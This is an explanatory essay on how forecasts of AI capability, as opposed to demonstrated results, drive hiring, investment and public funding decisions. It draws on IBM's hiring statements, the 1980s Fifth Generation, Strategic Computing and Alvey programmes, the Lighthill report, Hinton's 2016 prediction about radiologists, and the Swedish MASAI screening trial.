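# How anticipated rather than demonstrated AI capability drives economic and policy decisions

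## What acting on anticipated capability means

Firms stop hiring, investors pay for data centres and legislators write rules because of what they expect artificial intelligence (AI) to do in later years, often before there is evidence that it can. IBM provided an early example in May 2023, five months after ChatGPT's public release. Its chief executive, Arvind Krishna, expected to pause hiring for roles that AI could replace in the coming years, as Ford reported in *IBM’s CEO expects A.I. to be so good at back office work* (2023). IBM had about 26,000 roles that did not deal with customers, such as those in human resources, and Krishna thought AI and automation could easily replace 30 per cent of them over five years. That is 7,800 jobs, the figure in City AM's *IBM could replace almost 8,000 jobs with AI*. IBM replied that it had no blanket pause in place but was being very selective about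 jobs that did not directly involve its clients.

Krishna was acting on *anticipated capability*, which is what a decision-maker expects AI to be able to do by some future date. *Demonstrated capability* is what someone has already shown AI can do in a test, a trial or recorded use. An *anticipatory decision* is one that a decision-maker justifies by anticipated capability and makes before anyone has demonstrated that capability in the relevant setting. For example, a system that answers exam questions on employment law has not yet been shown to handle a sick-leave dispute involving a particular company's records and managers. The word "anticipatory" describes the order of events and does not imply a mistake. Many anticipatory decisions turn out well.

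### Four levels of evidence

People who argue about whether AI "works" are often citing different kinds of evidence. The most common kind is the benchmark score, the share of a fixed set of questions or tasks that a system gets right. Benchmarks are easy to repeat and good for comparing systems. They are less useful for judging how well a system would do a job, because somebody has already framed the question, gathered the material and decided what counts as a right answer. In an office, that preparation can be a large part of the work. A score of 90 per cent may also be worth little if a person has to check every answer to find the wrong ones.

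*Uplift*, the next level up, is the change in a worker's speed or output caused by access to AI. The most reliable way to measure it is a *randomised trial*, which assigns people or tasks by chance to work with or without AI, so that researchers can attribute a difference in results to the AI. Uplift can be smaller than a benchmark suggests, because the worker spends time writing requests, waiting and correcting the output. It can also be larger, because a system that fails when left alone may still help somebody who knows the subject.

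Then comes the *labour productivity* of a firm, meaning output per worker or per hour, which firm surveys usually measure as sales per employee. Here simple arithmetic shrinks most gains. Suppose a clerk spends 8 hours of a 40-hour week matching invoices to orders, and AI halves that time. The uplift on the task is large, but it frees only a tenth of the clerk's week. If clerks like this account for 5 per cent of the firm's working hours, the firm has freed 0.5 per cent of its hours. Even that does not reach the accounts unless the firm uses the time, by employing fewer clerks or by selling more. If the invoices now sit waiting for the same manager's signature, sales per employee stay where they were. A result at this level that sounds damning may therefore be compatible with real uplift below it: more than 90 per cent of executives said AI had had no impact on employment, and almost as many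 said the same of labour productivity, according to Tangermann (2026), in *90 Percent of Execs Say Oops, AI Didn't Help Productivity*. (Those answers are also opinions about productivity. What people say AI has done to productivity is a *perceived gain*, and it can differ from what a measurement would find.)

The productivity of a whole economy is even further removed from what AI can do. If firms accounting for a fifth of all working hours each saved 0.5 per cent of their hours, the national saving would be 0.1 per cent, too little to distinguish from ordinary variation. Some of a firm's gains also come at the expense of competitors, whose sales per employee fall as its own rise. This calculation leaves out anything firms could do only with AI, such as new products or processes designed around it, so the eventual effect could be larger. But it shows why AI can become capable years before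 the effect appears in the national accounts. It is therefore a mistake to conclude from flat national figures that AI cannot do a job, or to predict a boom from a benchmark.

### Three ways a forecast can fail

Acting on anticipated capability fails most obviously when the capability never arrives. A firm that laid off workers because it expected the capability must then hire again or manage with fewer people.

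Perhaps more often, the capability arrives earlier or later than expected. A delay can ruin people who relied on the forecast, because their loan and lease payments still fall due on schedule. *Governing Artificial Intelligence as a Macro Socio-Technical Regime* (2026) describes how investors commit money to AI infrastructure because they expect later revenue or productivity, and how financial exposure builds up in debts, valuations and half-used buildings if the returns do not arrive within the expected time. Early arrival causes a different problem, because a law or safeguard planned for 2030 cannot help against a capability that appears in 2027.

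The third possibility is that the capability arrives roughly as forecast, but people adopt it more slowly than expected or put it to a different use. In February 2026, IBM's chief human resources officer, Nickle LaMoreaux, said that AI could do most of the entry-level jobs of two or three years earlier. Yet IBM planned to triple its entry-level hiring that year, including for software developers, according to Axios' *IBM plans to triple entry-level hiring this year because of AI* (2026). The company had rewritten the jobs. Someone who knew in 2023 only that AI would become able to do those jobs would probably have guessed that IBM would cut entry-level hiring. This does not refute Krishna, whose forecast concerned back-office roles and runs to 2028. IBM was also still acting on forecasts. In remarks reported by Fortune (2026), LaMoreaux made a prediction that nobody could test at the time,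 that the most successful companies three to five years later would be the ones that had doubled down on entry-level hiring.

### When acting early pays

For some decisions, waiting for proof of what AI can do is riskier than acting without it. Power lines and data centres take years to build, so a company that waits for demand to appear will not have the capacity to meet it. A competitor that moves sooner may take a market that later entrants cannot win back. Some harms are also irreversible, and if the first proof that an AI system can help cause a disaster is an actual disaster, it comes too late to prevent the harm.

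The argument from competitors deserves more suspicion than the other two. *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* (2025), an analysis of the excitement around AI that would match people across most kinds of work, describes hype as shortening time horizons and pressing people to act before opportunities vanish. From inside a company, it is hard to tell whether an executive who feels that pressure is responding to a market that is really about to close or only to other executives who have read the same forecast.

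Waiting is useful when better information will arrive soon and the decision is hard to undo. For example, a firm that dismisses a team loses the team's knowledge of the work, and if it waits six months it can still dismiss the team then.

Some invented figures make the trade-off exact. A firm is considering whether to cut a team now. If AI proves able to do the team's work, the cut saves $10m; if not, the cut loses $15m in failed orders and rehiring. Let *p* be the probability that AI can do the work. The expected result, in millions of dollars, is

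10*p* − 15(1 − *p*) = 25*p* − 15,

which is above zero only when *p* is above 0.6. Now suppose that the same advance in AI would expose the firm to a $100m loss, through a new kind of fraud for instance, and that a $1m safeguard would avert it. The safeguard pays when 100*p* is greater than 1, that is, when *p* is above 0.01.

If a forecast puts *p* at 0.3, the cut loses $7.5m on average and the safeguard gains $29m. A manager who buys the safeguard and keeps the team is consistent, although colleagues may complain that she accepts the forecast for one decision and dismisses it for the other. The two decisions require different minimum probabilities because their errors cost different amounts.

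The figures also show how much waiting is worth. At *p* = 0.7, cutting now has an expected gain of $2.5m. If the firm could first run a trial that settled the question, it would cut only in the good case, for an expected gain of $7m before the cost of the trial. It should therefore be willing to pay up to $4.5m for the trial, in fees and delayed savings. An anticipatory cut should be compared with a cut made after a trial, so a forecast above the 0.6 threshold may still not justify acting today.

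In the saving example, *p* has to be the probability that the saving arrives, which depends on adoption as well as capability. An executive who is 80 per cent sure that AI will be able to do the work, and 70 per cent sure that the firm could then put it to use in time, has a *p* of 0.56 and should keep the team. The safeguard's threshold of 0.01 assumes that the loss is certain once the capability exists and that the safeguard always works. If the fraud would follow only one time in ten, and the safeguard would stop half of it, the threshold rises to 0.2. Very low thresholds are also hard to apply, because hardly anyone can tell a probability of 0.005 from one of 0.02, and at 0.005 the original safeguard is a waste of money. People can use a tiny chance of a huge loss to justify almost any expense if nobody has to defend the estimate.

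### Promises that turn into requirements

Decision-makers receive and weigh forecasts, but people also make them, and they circulate among those who need money, staff or permission. The *sociology of expectations*, a branch of the social study of science and technology, examines the effects forecasts have as they circulate.

It owes much to a doctoral thesis by the Dutch scholar Harro van Lente, *Promising technology* (1993). Van Lente followed expectations at three scales: a research project at the chemical company AKZO, where they shaped the research agenda and protected the project; the rise of membrane technology, where a community formed around a possible future product; and the worldwide race for high-definition television. His central claim was that promises turn into requirements. Somebody describes what a technology could do, others start to treat the description as a goal, and soon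 the people involved have to explain themselves if they aren't working towards it.

*Expectations in Nanotechnology and in Energy* (Borup and Konrad, 2004) describes the mechanism as a cycle. People start with a vague picture of a possible world and derive from it more specific functions that the technology would have to perform. Those functions define a protected space, typically a funded project, in which researchers can work without having to show a finished product. Their results prompt new promises and new requirements. Over many rounds, the gap between the promise and the actual work may narrow, but it does not always do so.

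Nerlich (2017) points out in *Promises, promises, promises* that a promise ordinarily creates an obligation, but these scholars use the word to mean something closer to potential, as in "a promising student". A technology can therefore disappoint without anybody having lied or broken their word. Promises of this kind can still bind other people. Joly and Le Renard (2021), who studied promises in fields including genetics and nuclear energy, say they create a horizon of expectation in which the new technology comes to look like a necessity.

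Van Lente later wrote a journal editorial on the field with Borup, Konrad and the sociologist Nik Brown, *The sociology of expectations in science and technology* (2006). *The Compulsory Imaginary* (2026), a study of essays about artificial general intelligence, takes from that editorial the idea that promising a technology creates conditions, such as investment, talent and legitimacy, that make the promise more likely to come true. It also borrows the term "vanguard vision" for a future projected with authority by the people closest to building it, who claim the right to define which futures are possible and which are desirable. These people know the most about the technology but also gain the most from being believed, so a listener can't easily tell whether their claims reflect knowledge or self-interest.

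Support can go as quickly as it came. In an *expectation cycle*, promises attract money and commitments, the promised results don't arrive on time, and backers withdraw or redirect their support. Borup and Konrad observed that expectations may then grow again, in the old form or a new one, and that one field can go through several collapses. Brown, writing about biotechnology, described hype and disappointment following each other in sometimes bewildering succession, but conceded that this picture might be exaggerated.

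The theory cannot show whether a particular forecast is right. It explains how promises attract resources, and true promises attract them in the same way as false ones. The fact that a company profits from a prediction about AI is therefore not evidence that the prediction is wrong. Borup and Konrad also admitted that scholars did not understand well how these dynamics differ between fields, so the history of nanotechnology or television cannot provide a timetable for AI.

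### Forecasts that change their own outcome

Many forecasts about technology, unlike weather forecasts, are *self-altering*, meaning that they change the outcome they predict because people act on them. A self-altering forecast is self-fulfilling when people's actions make the outcome more likely and self-defeating when they make it less likely. For example, a prediction that a bank will fail is self-fulfilling if depositors who believe it withdraw their money and cause the failure.

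The standard technological example is Moore's law, the observation by Intel co-founder Gordon Moore that the number of components on a chip doubles at a regular interval. It began as a fairly simple description of a young industry and became "an expectation and self-fulfilling prophecy", in the words of IEEE Spectrum's *The Multiple Lives of Moore’s Law*. Moore said he grew more relaxed about the name once the law "almost drove the semiconductor industry rather than just recording its progress" (quoted in van Gerven, *Gordon Moore (1929-2023) saw the future*). Mollick (2006) explains that companies use the law to predict where the industry will be, make that prediction a production goal, and confirm the law by meeting the goal. But Mollick also finds the praise for the law oddly out of place given its actual performance. Moore changed the interval from one year in 1965 to two in 1975. Predictions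 are easier to fulfil when people can revise them, so the case that Moore's law caused progress is weaker than its fame suggests.

When a forecast affects the outcome it predicts, the forecaster has to allow for that effect. Suppose that a new fraud will succeed with probability 0.6 if nobody expects it, and that a higher published forecast *f* prompts more precautions, so that the true probability is 0.6 − 0.5*f*. If a forecaster publishes 0.6, the fraud will succeed only 30 per cent of the time, and the forecaster will look like an alarmist. The only accurate forecast is 0.4, since 0.6 − 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.4. A self-fulfilling forecast instead makes the predicted event more likely. If the probability that a product arrives on time is 0.2 + 0.5*f*, an enthusiast who announces 0.8 raises it from 0.2 to 0.6, which is still lower than the forecast.

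Safeguards are hard to judge in the self-defeating case because, if the $1m safeguard works, the $100m loss never happens and the firm's records look the same as they would if the danger had been imaginary. Vague promises can also be self-defeating. In parts of nanotechnology, enthusiasm in policy circles coincided with "waiting games", in which companies held off developing concrete products because nobody could say what buyers would eventually want.

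A forecast that AI will replace workers can be self-fulfilling, and counting employees will not reveal whether AI is doing their work. A company that expects AI to replace its clerks may leave vacancies empty. The number of clerks then falls as forecast, whether software has taken over their work, the remaining clerks are working longer hours, or the work is not getting done. If IBM's back office had shrunk by 7,800 people through unfilled vacancies, the drop would have matched Krishna's forecast exactly but would not have been evidence of what AI could do.

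## Japan, the United States and Britain fund AI programmes in the 1980s

Forty years before Krishna's forecast, three governments decided within little more than two years to fund AI for capabilities it had not yet demonstrated. In October 1981, Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry announced the Fifth Generation project, a ten-year effort to build computers with something like human intelligence. Work began in 1982 and eventually cost more than ¥50 billion (about $400 million). The United States responded with the Strategic Computing Initiative. The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds research for the American military, spent $1 billion on it between 1983 and 1993, according to *Strategic Computing* (Roland and Shiman, 2002). British ministers announced the Alvey programme in April 1983, at an expected cost of £350m over five years.

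### What expert systems had shown by 1982

*Expert systems* impressed all three governments. These programs imitate a specialist's reasoning in one narrow field. An expert system has a knowledge base, which holds facts and "if... then" rules, and an inference engine, which applies the rules to a case. Programmers wrote the rules after interviewing specialists at length about how they thought.

In 1968 Edward Feigenbaum of Stanford University and his colleagues presented DENDRAL, generally regarded as the first expert system, which identified molecules from laboratory spectra. By 1980 the computer manufacturer Digital Equipment Corporation was using an expert system called XCON to work out which components each customer's order needed. By the middle of the decade the company estimated that XCON was saving it $40m a year. Companies rushed to buy expert systems, and start-ups offered students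 $30,000 salaries to leave graduate school.

Expert systems worked, but only in narrow fields, and they took a lot of labour to build. MYCIN, a medical expert system of the 1970s, took 20 person-years and had 475 rules, or about 24 rules per person-year. By 1983 a typical system had about 2,000 rules and could apply 50 to 100 of them a second. DARPA's goal was 30,000 rules at 12,000 a second. At MYCIN's rate, writing that many rules would have taken more than 1,200 person-years. DARPA therefore wanted a general-purpose "shell", an inference engine that would work in any field once somebody loaded the relevant knowledge. Researchers had already made one by removing the medical knowledge from MYCIN, but nobody had shown that a single shell could work equally well for a fighter pilot and an admiral.

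The Japanese engineers relied on *logic programming*. In a logic language such as Prolog, the programmer states facts and rules, and the computer answers questions by searching for a proof based on them. For example, if the programmer states that Ann is Bob's parent and Bob is Carla's, and defines a grandparent as a parent's parent, the computer can deduce that Ann is Carla's grandparent. The engineers aimed to build machines that would make huge numbers of these deductions in parallel. American AI researchers mostly wrote in Lisp, and several companies sold *Lisp machines*, computers with hardware designed to run it. Both approaches rested on the assumption that AI would need special computers.

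Robert Kahn, who ran DARPA's computing office and had helped design the internet's basic protocols, thought that chips, computer architecture and AI were ready for rapid progress. Many researchers blamed AI's earlier disappointments on slow computers, so they expected faster ones to remove the obstacle. DARPA also expected the consumer electronics industry to create a home market for machine intelligence, according to its plan, quoted in Gizmodo's *DARPA Tried to Build Skynet in the 1980s*.

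In December 1984, a year after Congress had approved the money, the Defense Science Board, a Pentagon advisory panel, issued a largely favourable review of the plan. The geneticist Joshua Lederberg, who had worked with Feigenbaum on DENDRAL, chaired the review. Frederick Brooks, who had led software development for IBM's System/360 computers, dissented. He thought the plan favoured glamorous ideas over achievable ones, and he recommended powerful microcomputers, which commercial competition was already improving.

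### How each programme became a reason for the next

In his first proposal, in September 1982, Kahn justified the spending by pointing to competition from Japan, which he said planned to spend five times as much as the United States on general-purpose AI technology. Feigenbaum made the same case in public. In 1983 he and the writer Pamela McCorduck published *The Fifth Generation*, which warned that Japan was about to take over AI, and he told a House committee that reasoning machines were inevitable. Many computer scientists thought he was an alarmist, but Congress listened. When DARPA's director, Robert Cooper, asked for $50m to start the programme, a senior congressional aide told him to spend substantially more.

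Feigenbaum knew the field as well as anyone, but he also had a financial interest in it as a shareholder and board member of a start-up, IntelliGenetics. The company, renamed IntelliCorp, won a $1.3m contract from the new programme in 1984 to develop a general-purpose shell.

Cooper didn't believe the warning he was passing on about Japan. He and Kahn had visited the country and concluded that the Japanese were far behind and on the wrong path. Cooper later admitted to Roland and Shiman that he had presented the Japanese as "the arch-enemies" anyway, and had used the argument "unabashedly" in private conversations with members of Congress.

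Competition from Japan probably helped Kahn sell his proposal more than it prompted him to make it. He had been trying to restore research budgets since 1979, after cuts earlier in the decade, and the Reagan administration was looking for military technology to fund. His draft of May 1983 replaced Japan with the Soviet Union as the main rival but proposed much the same research, so it is unlikely that the threat from either country had convinced him the research was needed.

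The Japanese project mattered more in Britain. A British delegation attended the October 1981 conference where Japan presented its plans. The following year the government set up a committee under John Alvey of British Telecom, at the request of an industry worried about foreign competition. On 28 April 1983 Lord Trefgarne, speaking for the government, told the House of Lords that Japan was making "a major national initiative" and that Britain had to respond (Hansard, 1983). When a peer asked how much Japan was spending, Trefgarne had no reliable figures beyond those in Alvey's report. The opposition complained that the government had taken eight months to reply to the report and was offering too little money, but no speaker asked whether the Japanese project was likely to work.

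The money was to support software engineering, chip design, better ways for people to use computers, and "intelligent knowledge based systems", which included expert systems. The government would pay £200m, covering all of the £50m for university research and half of the £300m for research in industry. Alvey had wanted the state to pay 90 per cent of the cost of some industrial projects, but ministers refused because they feared that a company paying only a tenth might do research for its own sake. This was sensible, because a company that has to find half the money has a reason to ask whether the forecast is true, although it may still get the answer wrong.

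Keliher (1987), in *Policy-making in information technology*, asked why a government opposed to picking winners had adopted a programme aimed at a few selected technologies. Part of the answer must be that other governments had already picked them. But each government's spending showed only what it expected AI to do. It did not demonstrate any capability, and Britain could mistake Japan's commitment for evidence that the technology would work.

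### Missed targets and a collapsing market

DARPA set unusually specific targets because Cooper thought Congress would not pay for general research. He insisted on three military applications: a driverless reconnaissance vehicle, a computerised assistant for fighter pilots, and a system to help naval commanders plan battles. Kahn thought researchers could not name their results in advance, and compared the demand to asking the explorers Lewis and Clark to describe what they would find. Cooper's approach won the money, but the promises then became requirements, much as van Lente's theory would predict. Engineers had to start designing the vehicle before anyone had invented the vision software it depended on.

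The vehicle was supposed to cross 50 kilometres of open country at up to 60 kilometres an hour, finding its own route and avoiding obstacles. DARPA cancelled both the vehicle and the pilot's assistant. Of the three projects, only the naval one succeeded, giving the navy two expert systems that did useful planning and analysis. Researchers never produced the general-purpose shell because they could not combine all the forms of reasoning they wanted in one program. Speech recognition and language understanding met or exceeded the goals set in 1983.

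The first serious budget cuts came mainly from efforts to reduce the federal deficit and had little to do with these results. Congress passed a deficit-reduction law in 1985, and because President Reagan protected his missile-defence programme, the cuts in 1986 and 1987 fell more heavily on projects like Strategic Computing. Jack Schwartz, who took over DARPA's computing office in late 1987, then withdrew support from expert systems because they were making too little progress. DARPA gradually shifted its attention to fast computers for scientific calculation, and the initiative ended quietly in June 1993.

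The market for Lisp machines collapsed in 1987. General-purpose workstations from companies such as Sun Microsystems had become fast enough to run Lisp programs at a lower price, so customers no longer needed special hardware. Brooks had been right about where progress would come from. The collapse is weak evidence about whether expert systems worked, since the same software could run on the cheaper machines. But even XCON became expensive to maintain as its rules multiplied, and expert systems could make absurd mistakes when a case fell outside their rules.

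Japan's project ended in 1992 with a similar problem. Its engineers had built working parallel computers and advanced the theory of logic programming, but ordinary computers could outperform their machines, and hardly anyone wanted to buy them.

Researchers call such a period of reduced funding and interest an *AI winter*. The term dates from 1984, at the height of the boom, when speakers at the main American AI conference warned that excessive enthusiasm would lead to disappointment and then to cuts. They had lived through the cuts of the 1970s, and their forecast was accurate. IntelliCorp and Teknowledge, another start-up that DARPA had paid to develop a shell, retreated to their earlier niches. Thinking Machines, which made parallel computers with up to 65,536 simple processors, filed for bankruptcy in 1994. Roland and Shiman mention the suspicion that DARPA's support had harmed the company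 by shielding it from the market for too long.

### Judging AI by its results: the Lighthill report

Britain had cut its funding for AI in the 1970s. In 1972 the Science Research Council, which funded university research, asked the applied mathematician James Lighthill to review the field. His 1973 report concluded that no part of AI had yet made the major impact researchers had promised. His main technical objection was the *combinatorial explosion*, the rapid growth in the possibilities a program must consider as a problem gets larger. If a program has ten options at each step, a five-step plan has 100,000 versions and a 20-step plan has 100 billion billion. A method that solves a small problem may therefore be useless for a real one. Based on the report, the government ended support for AI research at most British universities.

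Lighthill was largely right about the evidence he had, and the cuts saved Britain from paying for several years of slow progress. But his objection was weaker as a forecast, because DENDRAL had already shown one way around the combinatorial explosion, by using chemists' knowledge to rule out most possible molecules before examining the rest. Ten years later, Britain was paying to catch up in some of the work it had stopped funding. Alvey's committee also called for 780 more graduates in subjects related to information technology. Lighthill's cuts cannot explain most of that shortage, which went well beyond AI, but they probably contributed to it.

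DARPA tried a milder version of the same policy. George Heilmeier, its director from 1975 to 1977, demanded milestones and practical uses from AI researchers. He refused to continue a five-year speech-understanding programme because, at its end, no machine could follow human speech in anything close to real time. Yet speech later became one of Strategic Computing's successes. Expert systems had the most impressive record in 1983 but were among the programme's greatest disappointments, so ranking the two fields by demonstrated results would have put them in the wrong order.

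Heilmeier's decision may still have been right, because by the late 1980s speech researchers had much faster computers and had adopted statistical methods, and another five years of the old approach might have achieved nothing. But the episode does show why past results are a poor guide to research that depends on something outside the field, such as the price of computing. A firm thinking of replacing its clerks with software can wait for someone else to test it, but if a country's main funder of AI stops paying for research while it waits for evidence, much of that evidence will never appear.

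Stephen Squires, who rose through DARPA's computing office to become its head, gave small grants to promising ideas on the basis of forecasts, but larger ones only as each project worked and proved scalable. This method still required judgement, and DARPA dismissed Squires in 1993 after complaints that he had favoured certain manufacturers, including Thinking Machines.

### Were the programmes worth the money?

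Defenders point to the people the programmes trained, to parallel computing and to useful by-products. The best American example is DART, a program for planning military transport. Some say its contribution to the 1991 Gulf War justified everything the initiative had spent on AI, though a military advantage is hard to price. DARPA also paid for a service that let university researchers have their chip designs manufactured, which Roland and Shiman count among the clearest successes.

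Kahn was right that AI would need parallel computing, and today's AI models run on thousands of processors working together. But his forecast was decades early and of little use to the companies that acted on it. The parallel machines of the 1980s were very hard to program and suited only some problems, and the chips that later transformed AI came from the computer graphics market.

Defenders of Britain's Alvey programme point more to its effect on people than to its products. Stansell's *Alvey Provides Model for Collaboration* praises it for getting rival companies and universities to work together and for attracting leading scientists back to the country. Brian Oakley, who directed the programme until 1987, also credits it with creating a pool of skilled technologists. But in *Look Back in Alvey* he concedes that its overall impact was less than it might have been, and argues that paying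 for research is not enough to create a high-technology industry. Because he ran the programme, his concession is stronger evidence than the praise. Ministers had justified Alvey as a way to make the industry competitive, which is a different and harder goal than producing a better-trained workforce.

If the American aim was to stay ahead of Japan, it was met, since the United States increased its lead in AI and software during the decade. But if Cooper and Kahn were right that the Japanese were on the wrong path, the United States would have stayed ahead without the programme. It is usually hard to tell whether a safeguard prevented a harm or the harm would never have happened, and it is harder here because the people who funded the programme doubted the danger.

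In 1993 the General Accounting Office, which audits federal spending for Congress, noticed that DARPA had replaced its goal of machine intelligence with fast computing, but Congress did not ask why. Roland and Shiman, who wrote a history of the programme, want Congress to require a formal review after any project of this size. They nevertheless conclude that DARPA probably spent the money at least as well as most government research programmes do. They had no obvious reason to flatter DARPA, which had commissioned their history but withdrew its funding before they finished.

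That verdict compares Strategic Computing with other government programmes. A harder test is to compare it with other uses of the same money. In *Billion-buck voyage into unknown*, a review of their book, Bowen points out that Tim Berners-Lee developed the World Wide Web in the same period with almost no financial support, and wonders what would have happened if DARPA had funded networking instead of AI. The question relies partly on hindsight, but DARPA could have funded networking at the time. Kahn considered it central to his plan, and his colleague Barry Leiner chose to leave it out of the programme.

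## The 2016 forecast that AI would replace radiologists

In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a computer scientist whose research underlies modern AI, told the Machine Learning and the Market for Intelligence conference that "people should stop training radiologists now," according to the podcast Data Skeptic. Radiologists are the doctors who interpret X-rays and other medical scans. Hinton thought it "completely obvious" that within five years they would be outperformed by *deep learning*, a method that trains large networks of simple calculations on examples. He allowed that it might take ten years, and added that there were already plenty of radiologists.

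Hinton's forecast was due to come true between 2021 and 2026. The economist Joshua Gans, who was there when it was made, separates Hinton's prediction, that AI would take over diagnosis from images, from his prescription, that the training of radiologists should stop. Hinton was an expert on the first, but the second also depended on what else radiologists do and how many scans other doctors order. Nobody on the stage objected, and Gans found the argument compelling at the time. When he and his colleagues later studied radiologists' work for a book, they concluded that people would keep several roles in medical imaging for some time, such as choosing which images to take and overruling the machine.

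### What image-reading software had shown

The forecast was a reasonable extrapolation, because deep learning had recently transformed image recognition. Radiologists' experience with older software was less encouraging. Mousa's *AI isn't replacing radiologists* describes how computer-aided diagnosis of mammograms (breast X-rays) did well in trials in the 1990s. American regulators approved it in 1998, and from 2001 Medicare, the public insurance scheme for older people, paid radiologists an extra $7 per mammogram for using it. By 2010, radiologists were using it on about 74 per cent of the country's mammograms.

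Yet when researchers examined 430,000 mammograms taken at 43 clinics between 1998 and 2002, they found that clinics with the software did 20 per cent more biopsies and detected no more cancer. Doctors may have relied on the software too much. In a 2004 experiment, specialists who saw the computer's prompts found barely half of the cancers, while a second group read the same films without prompts and found 68 per cent.

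In 2017, a year after Hinton's remark, researchers released CheXNet, which detected pneumonia on chest X-rays more accurately than a panel of radiologists, so his forecast came true four years early on that one task. But Mousa also reports that the accuracy of such models can drop by as much as 20 percentage points on scans from other hospitals, where the equipment and patients differ.

### Students, training places and pay

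Some medical students took the warning seriously. In March 2018, one in six Canadian medical students who would otherwise have ranked radiology first said anxiety about AI had ruled it out. In Britain, 49 per cent of 484 students said AI made them less likely to consider radiology. Ridley reports in *Fear of AI may be scaring medical students from radiology* that one in six American students had decided against radiology as their favoured specialty for the same reason. In São Paulo, 26 of 101 students had at some point considered radiology, and 11 of those 26 had dropped the idea because of AI, according to *Impact of artificial intelligence on the choice of radiology as a specialty*.

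The effect on American training programmes was small. *Recent Trends in Diagnostic Radiology Application and Match Rates* (Futela, Malhotra and colleagues) reports that competition for places increased sharply between 2016 and 2018, with no consistent trend afterwards. Figures from APDR, the association of radiology programme directors, show a dip in competition. There were 55 places for every 100 applicants in 2018 and 64 in 2020, which fits the surveys, but by 2023 the number had fallen to 50. Even in 2020, the weakest year, there were about three applicants for every two places. Applications have since fallen again, by 15.5 per cent from their 2023 peak.

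The number of radiology training places grew from 1,099 in 2018 to 1,230 in 2025. In 2026 hospitals offered 1,268 and filled 1,238. The 2026 figures are sums of the categories in NRMP's *Main Match Results and Data 2026*, the official record of how American medical graduates are matched to training posts.

Radiologists' pay also went up. Mousa puts the average American income at $520,000 in 2025, 48 per cent more than in 2015, although inflation of about a third accounts for most of the increase. Fortune (2026) cites a job board's higher figure of $571,000, along with 4,333 vacancies in March 2026 that took 130 days on average to fill. Radiology Business' *NY Times revisits Nobel Prize winner’s prediction AI will render radiologists obsolete* reports that the Mayo Clinic in Minnesota has 55 per cent more radiologists than in 2016, but one famous hospital may not be typical. Jones (2026),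 in *Geoffrey Hinton said to stop training radiologists*, also cites 600 vacancies in the San Francisco Bay Area as evidence against the forecast, but these are for imaging technologists, who operate the scanners, rather than for radiologists.

### How a forecast can cause a shortage

An American radiologist spends four years at medical school and normally five more in hospital training. One doctor who was in the third year of college when Hinton made the forecast was still in the second year of residency when writing about it for The New Republic in October 2024.

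Suppose a country has 10,000 radiologists, and each year 400 retire and 400 students start five years of training. For five years, a forecast deters one in six of those students, until people notice that it is failing. The number of radiologists stays the same at first because students already in training continue to qualify. In years six to ten only about 333 qualify annually, leaving about 9,670 radiologists by the end of year ten. If the government notices the shortfall in year six and immediately adds training places, the first extra radiologists will qualify in year eleven.

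The loss is about 3 per cent of the workforce. If the need for radiologists rises by 3 per cent a year, the country will need about 13,440 by year ten and be 3,770 short. The forecast would have caused fewer than a tenth of those vacancies, and growing demand would have caused the rest.

The forecast probably contributed even less to the radiologist shortage in the United States, because other applicants took the places of the students it deterred. *As the Radiologist Shortage Continues, The Specialty Copes and Hopes for Change*, published by RSNA, the country's main radiological society, attributes the shortage to early retirements, more numerous and complex scans, and too few federally funded training posts. It also reports record interest among students. A forecast like Hinton's would do more damage in a country that already struggled to fill its training places, or if the people who fund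 training believed it. If American hospitals had followed his advice from 2018 to 2025, they would have given up 9,248 training places and could not have quickly replaced the radiologists they didn't train.

### The Swedish mammography trial

The best evidence on what AI can now do comes from MASAI, a randomised trial in Sweden's breast screening programme. Between April 2021 and December 2022, researchers assigned 105,934 women to one of two procedures. In the standard procedure, two radiologists read every mammogram. In the other, software scored each mammogram from 1 to 10 for cancer risk and marked suspicious areas for the radiologists. One radiologist read mammograms scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10.

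*Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in diagnosis, reports that radiologists using AI found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 without it, and that their reading workload fell by 44.2 per cent. At least one radiologist still read every mammogram, so the workload could not have fallen by much more than half.

The researchers also counted *interval cancers*, which doctors diagnose after a clear screening result and before the next screening is due. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, found 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without. They aimed to show that the rate with AI was no more than 20 per cent higher than the standard rate. The AI procedure passed narrowly, with a plausible range from 35 per cent lower to 18 per cent higher. Lund University's *AI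 support in breast cancer screening* announced "fewer missed cancer cases". There were fewer with AI, 82 against 93, but the plausible range includes no difference, so chance could explain the gap.

Radiologists correctly cleared 98.5 per cent of healthy women in both groups, so AI did not achieve this by raising more false alarms. Radiologists using AI found about 75 more cancers at screening, but interval cancers fell by only 11. Some of the additional cancers would presumably have been found at the next screening, and others might never have harmed the patient. The researchers did not measure deaths from breast cancer or such overdiagnosis, so nobody knows yet how many lives the extra detection saves.

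Results elsewhere are more mixed. An evaluation of Google's software in British breast screening also indicated better detection with less work, according to HospiMedica's *AI Boosts Breast Cancer Detection and Cuts Screening Workload* (2026). Yee's *Week in Review* (2026) describes a study of lung scans in which AI helped to flag more nodules but did not shorten reading time. Sánchez found that readers still rely too much on AI, and that their accuracy falls sharply when it misses a cancer or makes a wrong suggestion, although the studies behind this are smaller or weaker than MASAI.

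### Why better reading did not remove the job

Radiologists do a lot besides reading scans. When researchers followed staff radiologists at three hospitals in 2012, the radiologists spent 36 per cent of their time interpreting images. They spent the rest supervising examinations, discussing results with other doctors, teaching and deciding how to scan particular patients.

Demand for scans can also absorb the time that AI saves. If AI saves a share *r* of reading time, and the other tasks grow in step with the number of scans, each scan needs 1 − 0.36*r* as much of a radiologist's time as before. To keep the same number of radiologists busy, the number of scans must grow by a factor of

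1 / (1 − 0.36*r*).

If AI halved the time radiologists spend reading scans, their total workload would stay the same if the number of scans rose by 22 per cent, or by 56 per cent if AI did all the reading. American imaging per insured patient grew by 60 per cent between 2000 and 2008, when hospitals were replacing film with digital images. At one Vancouver hospital, going digital nearly doubled radiologists' productivity on CT scans within a year. Doctors ordered more scans because they could get results sooner, and according to Mousa no radiologists lost their jobs. Ageing also adds to demand, according to Issue Number One (2026), because older people have scans at least twice as often as everyone else.

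But the 36 per cent figure may be out of date. One reader replied to Mousa that many radiologists now work remotely and have almost no contact with patients. If reading scans takes up 90 per cent of a radiologist's day and is fully automated, the number of scans would have to grow tenfold to preserve the job.

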